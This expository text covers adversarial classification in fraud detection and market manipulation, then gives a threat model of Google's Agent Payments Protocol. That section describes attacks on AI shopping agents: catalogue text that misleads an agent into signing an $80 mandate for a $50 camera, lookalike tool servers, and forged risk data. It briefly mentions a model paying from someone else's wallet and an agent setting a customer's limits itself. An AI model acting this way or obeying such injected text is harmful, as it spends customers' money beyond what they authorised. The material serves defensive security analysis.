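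The best threshold is now €500. If only *n* fraudsters adapt and the others keep trying €900, a threshold *T* costs the bank *F*(*T*) + *nT*, where *F*(*T*) is the cost of false alarms. The bank should then choose €800 if *n* is below 50, €500 if it is between 50 and 133, and €200 if new arrivals push *n* above 133. The bank cannot learn what *n* will be from last month's data, because they record what fraudsters did before there was a threshold to avoid.

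Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explain in *Adversarial Classification* why retraining on recent data is not enough. Methods for drifting data allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. A bank that retrains every month learns what fraudsters did last month, and its new rule gives them a reason to change tactics again. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) write in *FraudFox*, which describes a fraud system in use at Amazon, that fraudsters "poke" around for holes and tend to gather close to the line between orders that pass and orders that go to an investigator.

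### Adversarial classification

Dalvi and colleagues turned the problem into a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Each case has features *x* and a true class *y*, which is + for malicious and − for innocent. Adversary changes a malicious case from *x* to *A*(*x*), and Classifier then labels what it sees. Their expected payoffs are:

- *U_C* = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) [*u_C*(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *V*(*x*)]
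- *U_A* = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) [*u_A*(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*))]

Here *u_C* and *u_A* are what each player gains or loses from a label, *V* is the cost of measuring the features, and *W* is the cost of changing them. Adversary looks for the lowest-cost change that gets a malicious case past Classifier, and makes that change only if its cost is less than the gain from passing.

Classifier can work backwards from this. The probability of seeing *x′* in a malicious case becomes

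*P_A*(*x′* | +) = Σ *P*(*x* | +), summed over every *x* for which *A*(*x*) = *x′*.

In the bank example, a fraudster who had planned to take €900 would now ask for €799. The classifier therefore moves the probability of the old €900 frauds to €799 and treats that amount as suspicious, even though no past fraud was for €799.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on email, using 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each one, the standard filter missed all 481, while a filter designed to anticipate the additions missed 93. Anticipation helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, with the standard filter missing 408 messages and the improved filter missing 164.

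These results overstate the method's effectiveness, because the improved filter had exact information about the spammer's costs and strategy. Dalvi and colleagues concede that real opponents are unlikely to have complete information about each other, but think each can make a rough guess.

Over many rounds, the game never reached a stable outcome. Spammers used words that the filter treated as innocent, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam, the spammers dropped them, and the filter came to treat them as innocent again.

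The bank would keep switching too. If the fraudsters pay just under €800, its best response is a €500 threshold, which stops them and costs only €20,000 in false alarms. Once they move down to €500, the bank does better by returning to €800. The frauds get through either way, but the bank stops fewer genuine customers, so its total cost falls from €70,000 to €55,000. The fraudsters then move back up. With these fixed choices, the game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

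### Committing first

One solution is for the bank to choose a rule and stick to it, knowing how fraudsters will respond. This is a Stackelberg game, which *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) defines as a game where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing the best response. If *b*(*T*) is the fraudsters' best response to threshold *T*, and *L* is the bank's total cost, the bank chooses the *T* that minimises *L*(*T*, *b*(*T*)). The last column of the table shows this calculation, which gives a threshold of €500.

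Research on strategic classification uses the same structure to model people who alter their data to get a favourable decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) sets out the usual assumptions: everyone sees the classifier, everyone has the same cost of altering their features, the designer knows that cost, and people alter their features only when the benefit exceeds the cost.

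The leader can also commit to choosing its threshold at random. Suppose the bank draws a threshold separately for each payment, using €500 with probability 3/8 and €800 with probability 5/8. A fraudster who asks for just under €800 succeeds five times in eight, so the expected take is 5/8 × €800 = €500, the same as from asking for €500. The bank therefore loses €50,000 to the 100 fraudsters and 3/8 × €20,000 + 5/8 × €5,000 = €10,625 to false alarms. The total of €60,625 is lower than the bank would lose with any fixed threshold against fraudsters who adapt.

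Drawing a separate threshold for each payment also matters. If the bank drew one threshold for the whole day, a fraudster could sacrifice one stolen card to find out what it was, then use the others accordingly.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker

Both approaches described so far require the bank to know what fraudsters want and what their attacks cost. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, David Banks and others developed, drops this requirement. The defender treats the attacker's decision as uncertain and assigns probabilities to the payoffs that motivate it.

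Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, apply this to the game that Dalvi and colleagues defined. Instead of assuming that a fraudster will certainly turn *x* into *x′*, or certainly not, the classifier uses a probability *p*(*x* → *x′*):

*P_A*(*x′* | +) = Σ *p*(*x* → *x′*) *P*(*x* | +)

To estimate *p*(*x* → *x′*), the defender simulates *K* attackers. For each one, the defender randomly draws a gain from success, a cost of attacking, an appetite for risk and a belief about the chance of detection, then finds the best attack for that attacker. The estimate is the share of attackers who turn *x* into *x′*. If the defender knew all the payoffs, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the formula would reduce to the one in the 2004 model.

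The bank can do something similar with four guesses about how fraudsters will behave. The probabilities are invented.

| What the fraudsters do | Probability | Cost at €800 | Cost at €500 | Cost at €200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying €900 | 0.1 | €5,000 | €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Make one payment just under the threshold | 0.5 | €85,000 | €70,000 | €80,000 |
| Do the same, but give up if it brings in less than the €250 they pay for a stolen login | 0.3 | €85,000 | €70,000 | €60,000 |
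| Split €900 into several smaller payments | 0.1 | €95,000 | €110,000 | €150,000 |
| Expected cost | | €78,000 | €69,000 | €79,000 |

The bank doesn't need exact probabilities to choose between €500 and €800. €800 is better by €15,000 in the first and last rows, and €500 is better by the same amount in the two middle rows. So the bank should prefer €500 to €800 whenever it thinks the middle rows are together more likely than not. A fraud team can debate how likely those rows are without agreeing on a fraudster's finances.

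The hardest probability to estimate is the attacker's own belief about detection. To guess it, the bank has to consider what the fraudster thinks the bank expects, and this reasoning about each other's beliefs can continue indefinitely. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a deliberately vague probability there. This is reasonable, but the result then partly reflects the defender's opinions, which may be wrong even though the method makes them explicit.

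### Experiments with card fraud

In *Adversarial learning in credit card fraud detection*, Zeager, Sridhar and colleagues (2017) applied the game-theoretic approach used in spam filtering to real card transactions. Their detector was a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of a payment's features into a probability of fraud. They found the strategy that would get the most fraudulent payments past the detector, assumed fraudsters would adopt it, and retrained the detector to catch them.

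Over several rounds, the detector's AUC rose relative to that of an unchanged detector. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random fraud as more suspicious than a random genuine payment. The transactions were real, but the fraudsters' response was an assumption, so the experiment shows only that a bank can prepare for fraudsters who respond as it expects.

Mead, Lewris and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, replaced the attacker's assumed strategy with a program that learned one by trial and error. They built the fraud detector from samples of nearly 86 million card transactions. The program practised on 200 stolen cards, paying $50 for each. It gained $5 from a small purchase or $50 from a large one, and lost the card when a purchase was first declined or after five purchases.

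The program soon learned the most profitable sequence of purchases against a detector with a fixed threshold. When the researchers changed the threshold after every 64 cards, the program captured a smaller share of the available money. Changing it every 32 or 16 cards reduced the share further, but more frequent changes brought little extra benefit.

Suppose that, in the bank example, the bank and the fraudsters each respond to what the other did the month before. The bank's monthly costs then cycle through €85,000, €20,000, €70,000 and €55,000, averaging €57,500. That is less than the €70,000 cost of the best fixed threshold, because the fraudsters are always slow to notice a change.

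However, Mead and colleagues' detector was weak, with three features and an AUC of 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. They also measured only how much the fraudster captured, whereas a bank would also have to count the genuine customers it turned away each time it lowered the threshold.

### Market manipulators and trading models

Spoofing is the best-studied adaptive attack in financial markets. A trader places large orders without intending to trade, so that others see false supply or demand, then cancels them after the price has moved. *Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) sets a program that disguises spoofing against a program that detects it. The market is simulated because regulators have not identified enough real spoofing to train on.

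The manipulator bought shares, placed deceptive orders to push the price up, and sold. In other runs it pushed the price down. A neural network learned to alter the manipulator's orders to resemble those of a market maker, a legitimate trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time. The researchers then retrained the detector on the disguised orders, trained a new disguise against the new detector, and repeated the process. They tested each version on 2,048 sets of orders.

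| Strategy | Average payoff | Price effect, relative to the original | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 411 | 1 | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | 0.50 | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 0.30 | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 0.22 | 0% | 100% |
| Same buying and selling, no deceptive orders | 324 | 0 | – | – |

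Each disguise fooled the existing detector almost every time, but by the second round the manipulator earned no more than it would have by trading without the deceptive orders. A detector can therefore remove the profit from manipulation even when it fails to catch the manipulator, because evading it makes the attack less effective.

But the neural network was trained to fool the detector while staying close to the original orders, not to make money. A program trained on profit might have found a better disguise, and Wang and Wellman acknowledge that a cleverer adaptation could keep more of the manipulation's effect.

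A manipulator can also target the models that other traders use to predict prices. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) trained such models on the order books (an exchange's lists of outstanding offers to buy and sell) of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each model used one minute of data to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, a typical margin in this kind of trading.

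The researchers then calculated which extra orders would mislead each model most. For one neural network trained on Ford, orders worth about $24,000 on average cut accuracy from 37% to 7%. Random orders worth more than $2 million cut it by only about three percentage points. Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about twenty times as much as Ford's and traded less, so an attacker could not make such fine adjustments.

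Goldblum and colleagues say nobody could carry out this first attack, because it requires knowing the future and the victim's model. They therefore used past data to design a fixed pattern of orders, then tested it on later data and other models. A pattern built to fool one neural network on Ford stock also fooled a network of a different design in 40% of the cases tested, while adding about 0.8% to the volume on the order book.

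*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) also reports patterns that fool trading models even when the attacker does not know how the models work, and concludes that the risk is higher than expected. However, an attacker who causes a wrong prediction may not profit from it. In Goldblum and colleagues' simulation, other traders do not react to the attacker's orders, and the victim's response does not move the price. Real spoofers also risk prosecution. Trading agents built on language models give attackers more ways to interfere, because they read news as well as prices.

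### Work on fraud detectors since 2025

Recent studies pay more attention to what a fraudster can actually change. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the findings depend on this by attacking the same detectors under three sets of rules. In the first, the attack could ignore financial constraints. In the second, it could also ignore them, but the researchers discarded invalid results afterwards. In the third, it had to respect the constraints while searching.

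The difference was largest on records from the lender Lending Club, where the task is to predict loan defaults. Valid records have to meet constraints such as a loan's instalment agreeing with its amount, interest rate and term. An average of 3.7 attacks succeeded when the researchers discarded invalid records afterwards, compared with 2,832.3 when the attack was restricted to valid records throughout and changed only what a borrower could change, so a bank that used the first method would wrongly think its model nearly immune.

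Realistic limits can help or hinder an attacker. On a dataset of online payments, keeping records valid while searching for attacks increased the number that worked, but restricting changes to fields that a fraudster controls suppressed them. These limits could also change which type of model looked most robust. However, the benchmark treats each payment in isolation and doesn't model a fraudster's limited supply of stolen cards or effort to maximise profit.

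An older experiment suggests that attack success rates in the laboratory can differ greatly from those a bank would see. Cartella and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, reached a 100% success rate against a model trained on a public credit dataset. When they tested attacks of this kind on a production fraud-detection system, it accepted 13.6% of the fraudulent examples. Even at that rate, a lot of fraud would get through if fraudsters could make many attempts.

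FraudFox, the system at Amazon, is a working example of a defence that expects adaptation. It decides whether to pass an order by comparing the expected profit from passing it with that from investigating it. An order passes if its probability of fraud is below

*s* = 1 − (*vd* − *c*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

where *v* is the price, *m* the profit margin, *d* the share of the price lost to a fraud, *c* the cost of an investigation and *f* the cost of annoying an honest customer. With invented values of *m* = 0.1, *d* = 0.9, *c* = $5 and *f* = $20, a $500 order passes if the probability of fraud is below about 14%, and a $50 order if it is below about 43%.

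Fraudsters can escape detection by staying just on the passing side of this line, as they can with the bank's threshold. FraudFox therefore gives each past order a weight of β*e*^(−α*D*) when it learns, where *D* is the order's distance from the line and α and β are adjustable settings, so frauds that only just passed count most. Butler and colleagues report a visible reduction in losses since FraudFox was introduced. Because it responds to what fraudsters have already done, it needs less theory about their motives than a Stackelberg model does, but it can learn only after someone has lost money.

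New types of model may also bring back old weaknesses. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested models pretrained on large numbers of tables and found them generally more vulnerable to evasion than the best older models. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated attacks do not fully represent borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks, and calls for threat models that do.

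### Do fraudsters behave as the models assume?

The assumption that attackers maximise profit is plausible for organised groups, and software such as the card-fraud program that Lunghi and colleagues built can maximise profit for people who would not work out the best strategy themselves. But Dalvi and colleagues expect many real opponents to act suboptimally, and assuming a perfect opponent can be expensive. If the fraudsters in the bank example never adapted, choosing €500 over €800 would cost the bank €15,000 a month without any benefit.

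*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) models the attacker's mistakes using prospect theory, a psychological account in which people weigh losses differently from gains and misjudge probabilities. It proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium still exists if the available choices are bounded and the payoffs change without sudden jumps. This makes the defender's problem solvable in principle, but a bank would still have to find out how fraudsters judge risk, and it sees their choices only when they attack.

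In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the defence perfectly. They showed that an attacker could instead learn enough to get past some simple spam filters by sending them queries. Card thieves can learn about fraud controls in the same way by making purchases, though they lose some cards in the process. Money launderers can learn from enforcement. In the model in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), they estimate the threshold from the lowest suspicion score among frozen accounts. A real launderer would see the freezes but not the scores, so the estimate would be much rougher.

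Secrecy can make a defence much more effective. If an insider tells fraudsters which threshold the bank's lottery has drawn for each payment, they take €800 when they can and €500 otherwise. The bank's total cost then rises from €60,625 to €79,375, which is worse than with a fixed threshold of €500 that everyone knows. In markets, *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) studied hiding part of the order book from traders. It found that the effort and risk of probing for the hidden part outweighed the value of the information to spoofers.

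**Attackers give something up when they change tactics.** Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, argue that a model has to include the attacker's trade-off between evading the classifier and keeping the attack effective. The simulated spoofers faced this trade-off, and so does a fraudster who takes €500 instead of €900 to avoid detection.

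The assumption is weakest for features that fraudsters can easily change, such as the wording of a payment description or, with software, the number of payments. These features will keep becoming less useful to a detector as fraudsters change them. A detector does better with features that are hard to change, such as the age of an account. A bank can also use audits to discourage manipulation. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds the risk of an audit to the attacker's calculation, although the benefit collapses when audits fail to detect the manipulation.

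A bank that doubts all three assumptions can use robust optimisation, which means choosing the rule with the least bad worst result across a set of plausible attackers. The threshold lottery already limits the worst result in this way. If each fraudster makes only one payment and cannot see the draw, no payment amount raises the bank's expected cost above €60,625, whether the fraudster is calculating, confused or fond of gambling. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) report that their method for training classifiers remains effective when the attacker differs from the one they modelled.

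The usual practical version is adversarial training, which adds simulated attacks to the training data. It was the strongest defence tested in FraudBench. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, from the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, reports that on real card data the method prevented performance drops of about 30%, but reduced performance by less than 7% when nobody was attacking. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) found that training market-making programs against an adversary improved their results even when no adversary was present. However, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* warns that training against one type of change typically gives no guarantee against others.

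Defenders can also assume too capable an attacker. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) argues that fraudulent transactions are unlikely to imitate genuine ones perfectly, and that a classifier trained to expect perfect imitation performs worse. The paper therefore limits how much the simulated attacker can alter the data.

The bank example shows how sensitive the method is to such limits. Across the four guesses about fraudsters' behaviour, the worst costs are €95,000 at a threshold of €800, €110,000 at €500 and €150,000 at €200. Robust optimisation over fixed thresholds therefore gives €800, the same threshold a bank would choose if it ignored adaptation. This is because a fraudster may split payments, which no limit on single payments can stop. If the bank instead applies its threshold to the total leaving each account in a month, splitting no longer helps. The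 worst costs at the same thresholds become €85,000, €70,000 and €80,000, so the best choice is €500 again. The bank would have to recalculate its false alarms, since more genuine customers spend €500 in a month than in a single payment.

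## Payment agents: a complete threat model of the Agent Payments Protocol

When an agent shops with a customer's card, the merchant and the bank have to decide whether the customer authorised the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives them signed records, called mandates, of what the customer has authorised the agent to buy or pay. The first version of AP2, released in 2025, covered card purchases with the customer present. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, also lets an agent buy while the customer is away. Outsiders can check a threat model of AP2, unlike one of a bank's private system, because the specification and sample code are public and researchers have attacked both versions.

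### How AP2 works

The official specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant supplies a signed checkout, which lists the goods and the price, and completes the sale.
- The credential provider, typically a digital wallet, holds the customer's payment details and releases a credential for one purchase.
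- The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential fits this checkout and takes the payment.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the customer reads and approves a mandate.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The shopping agent normally uses one, and the other three roles may. One company can play several roles, or all five.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate, each with an open and a closed form. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the customer authorised the purchase of certain goods, and a payment mandate proves to the credential provider and the processor that she authorised the payment. The closed form covers a specific basket and amount. The open form sets limits, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted payees, before any basket exists.

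A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed checkout. This ties the two mandates together, so a thief who steals a payment mandate for groceries cannot use it to buy a laptop.

With the customer present, a purchase runs as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the checkout.
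2. The agent writes the two closed mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the customer.
3. She approves, and the trusted surface obtains signatures made with her own key or that of a trusted company that provides agents.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a credential.
5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed, and the processor takes the payment. The agent receives a receipt for each mandate.

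If the customer will be away, she approves open mandates before the agent starts shopping. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. Once the agent has found the goods, it signs the closed mandates itself, and the merchant and the credential provider check that these stay within her limits. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what she approved and what each party saw, though the specification does not set how long anyone must keep them.

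AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and requires implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. An injected agent may choose a bad product, but the limits in the mandate are supposed to keep the loss "strictly bounded". Ordinary code outside the model has to check those limits.

The rule against double spending fits this assumption badly. A shopping agent must not sign overlapping closed mandates under the same open mandate, but the credential provider, the card network and the processor *may* reject such mandates and are not required to. The rule therefore relies on the shopping agent to comply, even though implementers are supposed to distrust it.

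AP2 covers only authorisation and leaves catalogues and baskets to a separate commerce protocol. Google designed it for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), where mandates are an optional extension. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension applies only if both the business and the shopping platform support it, so a merchant cannot assume that every agent's order comes with a mandate.

### From five phases to 48 threats

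*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest published threat model of version 0.2 of the protocol. It divides a transaction into five phases: setting up keys and identities, forming the basket, authorising the mandates, checking and using them, and keeping the records. The order can vary. If a customer will be away when the agent shops, she approves her limits before it forms a basket, so the third phase begins before the second.

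AP2 does not specify how agents reach their tools or each other, so two systems that both follow it can face different threats. Aviv and colleagues distinguish five architectures, and count an arrangement as separate only if it exposes at least one threat that the others do not:

- A single shopping agent exchanges messages with a single merchant agent, as in Google's sample code.
- Each of these agents also has its own tool server, a program that supplies functions such as product search.
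- Each side consists of several specialised sub-agents.
- A marketplace presents one identity to the shopping agent and hides the individual sellers behind it.
- The shopping agent and the merchant agent use the same tool server.

Sharing a server between the buyer's and seller's agents is especially risky because whoever controls it can influence both sides of the same sale, for example by altering the prices the buyer's agent compares and the stock the seller's agent reports.

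The threat model has four kinds of attacker: users, merchants, the developers and operators who run the system, and outsiders. Only people and organisations count as malicious, so a hijacked shopping agent is part of the attack surface, and the attacker is whoever hijacked it. The threat model therefore has no attacker profile for an agent that exceeds its authority unprompted, like the OpenAI model that paid its costs from someone else's wallet. The catalogue includes one similar case, a shopping agent that fills in missing limits itself instead of asking the customer.

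The eleven attack surfaces consist of seven roles and systems, two communication channels, and two bodies of data (signed records, and outside material such as catalogues). The eighteen capabilities include fourteen forms of access, from holding a signing key to writing a tool server's replies, and four kinds of knowledge. For each one, the researchers record which attackers have it from the start and which would have to obtain it. A merchant already has the key that signs checkouts, for instance, while an outsider would have to steal it. The six goals are:

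1. to cause a payment that nobody authorised
2. to obtain a valid signature on something the user did not intend
3. to stretch a genuine authorisation, for example by using it twice
4. to read confidential data
5. to deny a genuine purchase
6. to stop a genuine purchase from going through

Aviv and colleagues used the seven layers of MAESTRO to search for threats, and recorded the attacker, attack surface, capability, architecture and goal for each. They found 48 threats and grouped them by what each attack corrupts.

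| Family | What the attack corrupts | Threats | Rated High | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The information from which an agent writes a mandate | 10 | 2 | Catalogue text leads an agent to request a higher limit |
| Authority spoofing | The link between a signature and whoever it stands for | 9 | 1 | A thief copies an agent's signing key |
| Supply-chain and trust-root subversion | The software, registries and tools that agents rely on | 13 | 3 | A lookalike tool server receives an agent's requests |
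| State-binding failures | The match between what the user authorised and what happens | 9 | 1 | An agent uses one mandate for several purchases |
| Accountability failures | The record of who did what | 7 | 1 | A marketplace's name hides the seller who set the price |

Grouping by phase or by goal would have put threats with unrelated fixes together, but the chosen grouping also has categories that are hard to tell apart. If the trusted surface shows a summary that differs from the signed text, the threat counts as semantic manipulation. If an attacker shows the customer a decoy consent screen, it counts as authority spoofing. The customer would have trouble distinguishing the two, but they need different fixes. The first requires a display that matches the signed text, and the second requires proof that the display is genuine.

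### How a $50 camera comes to cost $80

Aviv and colleagues built a testbed and demonstrated five attacks that together cover all eight High threats. In one, a customer asks her agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 while she is away. The agent's consent sub-agent compares each proposed mandate with her request. A dishonest merchant wants authority to charge more than $50.

1. A software release has changed the consent sub-agent's instructions. It used to raise an alarm whenever an amount exceeded the customer's limit or a requested restriction was missing. It now accepts such deviations if the circumstances seem to justify them. The merchant need not cause this change and can simply exploit it.
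2. The merchant's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The shopping agent turns this into an open payment mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money. The consent sub-agent accepts the catalogue's explanation and raises no alarm.
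4. The trusted surface shows the customer a camera expected to cost $50, and presents the $80 ceiling and the unrestricted payee as headroom for the checkout. She approves.
5. The merchant signs a checkout for the same camera at $80, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The price is within the ceiling, so the limit does not stop the sale.

Every signature is valid, and nobody has stolen a key. The merchant cannot charge more than $80, so the loss is bounded as promised, but the merchant supplied that limit.

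The attack needs the altered instructions, the catalogue text and the quote, so in an attack tree they would sit under an AND node, and a safeguard against any of them would stop it. Aviv and colleagues propose safeguards for all three:

- **Altered instructions.** The operator treats sub-agents' instructions as versioned software and records every change. The shopping agent refuses instructions that do not belong to an approved release, and ordinary software outside the model enforces the alarm rule.
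- **Catalogue text.** The system keeps track of which text came from the merchant. Such text may report a price or a fee, but it can never justify a higher ceiling or a missing restriction.
- **Quote.** The operator fixes the format of the tool's replies. The trusted surface displays the exact maximum and says so when the payee is unrestricted. It rejects a maximum above the customer's limit, or an unrestricted payee that she has not explicitly authorised, and it signs only what it has displayed.

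Comparing $80 with $50 is the most dependable of these, because it doesn't require judging the merchant's explanation. It works only if the trusted surface gets the $50 figure from the customer, since a shopping agent that has accepted the merchant's explanation could report her limit as $80. She would need to enter the limit on the trusted surface herself, or ordinary software would have to record it before the agent reads anything from a merchant.

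The demonstration shows that the chain can work, but not how often it would. Some customers would notice an $80 ceiling on a $50 purchase, but others would accept it because hotels and petrol stations routinely authorise more than the final bill.

A signature protects a decision after someone has made it, but does not protect the information that shaped it. Aviv and colleagues point out that a formal analysis of the protocol that covers only the signed records will not reveal an attack that happens before anyone signs. The problem also occurs outside AP2. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, found weak links between intent and payment, and misuse under valid authorisation, in systems that pay over blockchains.

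### Attacks that need no persuasion

Of the five demonstrations, only the camera attack depends on text that misleads a model, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not stop the other four.

In one attack, two rival shops use the same payments platform, whose agents and credential provider share a layer of tools. One shop runs a tool server with nearly the same name as the official quote tool, and some of the shopping agents' requests go there by mistake. The server returns correct quotes, so nothing looks wrong, but it also collects the identifiers of live transactions. The shop then uses an identifier to call functions reserved for the credential provider, which accepts the call because it arrived on a legitimate channel. To prevent this, the operator can tie each tool name to a single server and require every call to carry a signature that identifies the caller's role.

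Another attack exploits a credential provider that serves many merchants and stores their approvals together without recording which merchant each belongs to. A merchant collects transaction references, submits them through its own account, and receives a payment token belonging to a rival's customer. The provider can prevent this by recording the merchant with each approval and checking it on every request.

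Before the shopping agent has found a merchant, an attacker can also offer it a web address that differs from the official one by a single character. If the agent compares addresses loosely, it accepts the false one and falls back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer protections against reused mandates. Requiring an exact match and allowing no fallback prevents this.

The last attack matters most for fraud classifiers because it lets a thief set his own risk score. In Google's sample implementation, the shopping agent fills in the risk data that accompanies the payment mandate, and nobody verifies where the values came from. A thief with a stolen card can run his own shopping agent, enter a low risk score, and state that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. The credential provider and the processor accept these values and skip the check. Aviv and colleagues would accept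 risk data only if an authorised source has signed it.

### Ranking the threats

A list of 48 threats doesn't tell a payment company where to start. Aviv and colleagues ranked them with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which OWASP maintains. They used version 0.5, in which the score is

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) / 2 × ThM × MF

CVSS is the standard severity score for software flaws, from 0 to 10. AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, adds up the scores for ten traits of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. ThM reflects how mature the attack is and is 0.97 for an attack that researchers have demonstrated but criminals have not used. MF reflects safeguards already in place and is 1 if there are none.

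The planting of misleading context before a mandate is signed, as in the merchant's catalogue, has a CVSS score of 8.3. It gets full marks for unpredictable behaviour, planning, use of context and opacity, half marks for autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity and interaction with other agents, and nothing for self-modification. That makes 4 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 6.5, and the final score is

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 × 1 = 7.178, or 7.2 after rounding.

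Eight threats score High (7.0 to 8.9) in at least one architecture, and none scores Critical (9.0 or above).

The scale's designers chose to average the two numbers, which has odd effects. Half of the score measures how agent-like the system is, so a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 still needs at least 4.5 points for agent traits to count as High. With 4 points it scores 6.8, which is Medium. The theft of a signing key could be disastrous and still rank below a misleading product page, because it has little to do with how a model behaves.

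OWASP dropped the average in a later version, 0.8. There the CVSS score is the starting point, and the agent traits close part of the gap between it and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × AARS / 10 × ThM) × MF

In this formula, AARS still means the sum of the ten traits, although version 0.8 uses the name for the whole uplift. The table applies both formulas to the scores that Aviv and colleagues assigned. The version 0.8 results are approximate because that version's list of traits differs slightly.

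| Threat | CVSS | Agent traits | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading context before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2, High | 9.4, Critical |
| One agent reuses a mandate | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3, Medium | 9.3, Critical |
| Several agents use a mandate at once | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7, Medium | 9.4, Critical |

Under the old formula, a team would deal with misleading context first and could leave reused mandates for later, but the new formula makes the two equally urgent because OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent. The new formula avoids the strange result for stolen keys, but it gives severe flaws similar scores near the top of the scale, so it is less helpful for prioritizing them. OWASP also warns that the scores are not evenly spaced, so a step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same increase in risk as a step from 9 to 10.

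Neither formula estimates how likely an attack is. The multiplier differs by only 3% between a demonstrated attack and one that criminals actually use, and neither formula includes the attacker's costs or the sum at stake. A payment company could supplement the bands with the expected-profit calculation from attack trees. Suppose one shopping agent in a hundred has the loosened consent rule, and half of its customers would approve the $80 ceiling. The merchant would gain an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $30 = $0.15 per attempt. That is very little, but the merchant can use the same catalogue text on every agent that reads it, so each further attempt costs almost nothing.

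### Checking the catalogue, the scores and the scanner

To test whether the catalogue was complete, Aviv and colleagues compared it with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. They ran it once for each architecture, which produced 124 threat descriptions. A second language model matched these to the catalogue, and the researchers reviewed the matches. STRIDE-GPT fully described 19 of the 48 threats, partly described 13 and missed 16. The missed threats included four of the seven accountability failures but only one of the nine kinds of authority spoofing. All 124 descriptions matched something in the catalogue, so the program found nothing new. Two outside specialists then examined the 16 missed threats and, after settling one disagreement, accepted all of them as valid and distinct.

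This is good evidence that a quick automated analysis leaves gaps, but weak evidence that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE, because people built one list and a program generated the other in five runs. A second set of runs, or a human team with a well-drawn diagram, might have found more. The researchers also didn't review the cases where the second model reported no match, so 32 may be too low. The absence of new threats is weak evidence of completeness, since both analyses started from the same description of AP2 and would miss any danger it omitted.

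A separate check tested the scores, which one person had assigned. Eight participants from universities and industry each rated 15 threats from a set of 25. They filled in the components of the score but did not calculate the result or choose a band. Their answers produced the original band in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5%.

People who follow the same instructions therefore tend to reach the same band, but they would do so even if the formula were a poor guide to risk, because they all used it. Agreement on bands can also hide how close a threat's score is to the border. If a rater scored the misleading context threat half a point lower on a single trait, its total would fall from 7.2 to 6.9, which would move it from High to Medium. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.98, so 25 threats are too few to establish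 how strong the agreement is.

Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that reads an AP2 system's source code, compares the data formats that different roles use, and runs test attacks. They measured its recall, the share of applicable threats that it detects.

| Architecture | Threats in the test | Detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tool servers | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Several sub-agents | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
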